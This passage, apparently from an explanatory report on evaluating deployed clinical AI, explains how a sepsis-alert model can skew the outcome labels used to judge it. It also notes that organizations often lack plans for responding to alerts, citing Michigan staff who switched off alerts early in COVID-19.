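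A deployed system can also change the data used to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and there were signs of organ damage. An alert may prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. An alert that prevents organ damage by prompting early treatment may instead count as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely, although the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

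Someone also has to decide what to do when an alarm goes off, but participants in NIST's workshops said organizations often have no clear plan. Michigan's staff could switch off the sepsis alerts within weeks of the first COVID-19 patients, but without accuracy figures they couldn't know how many useful warnings they were losing.
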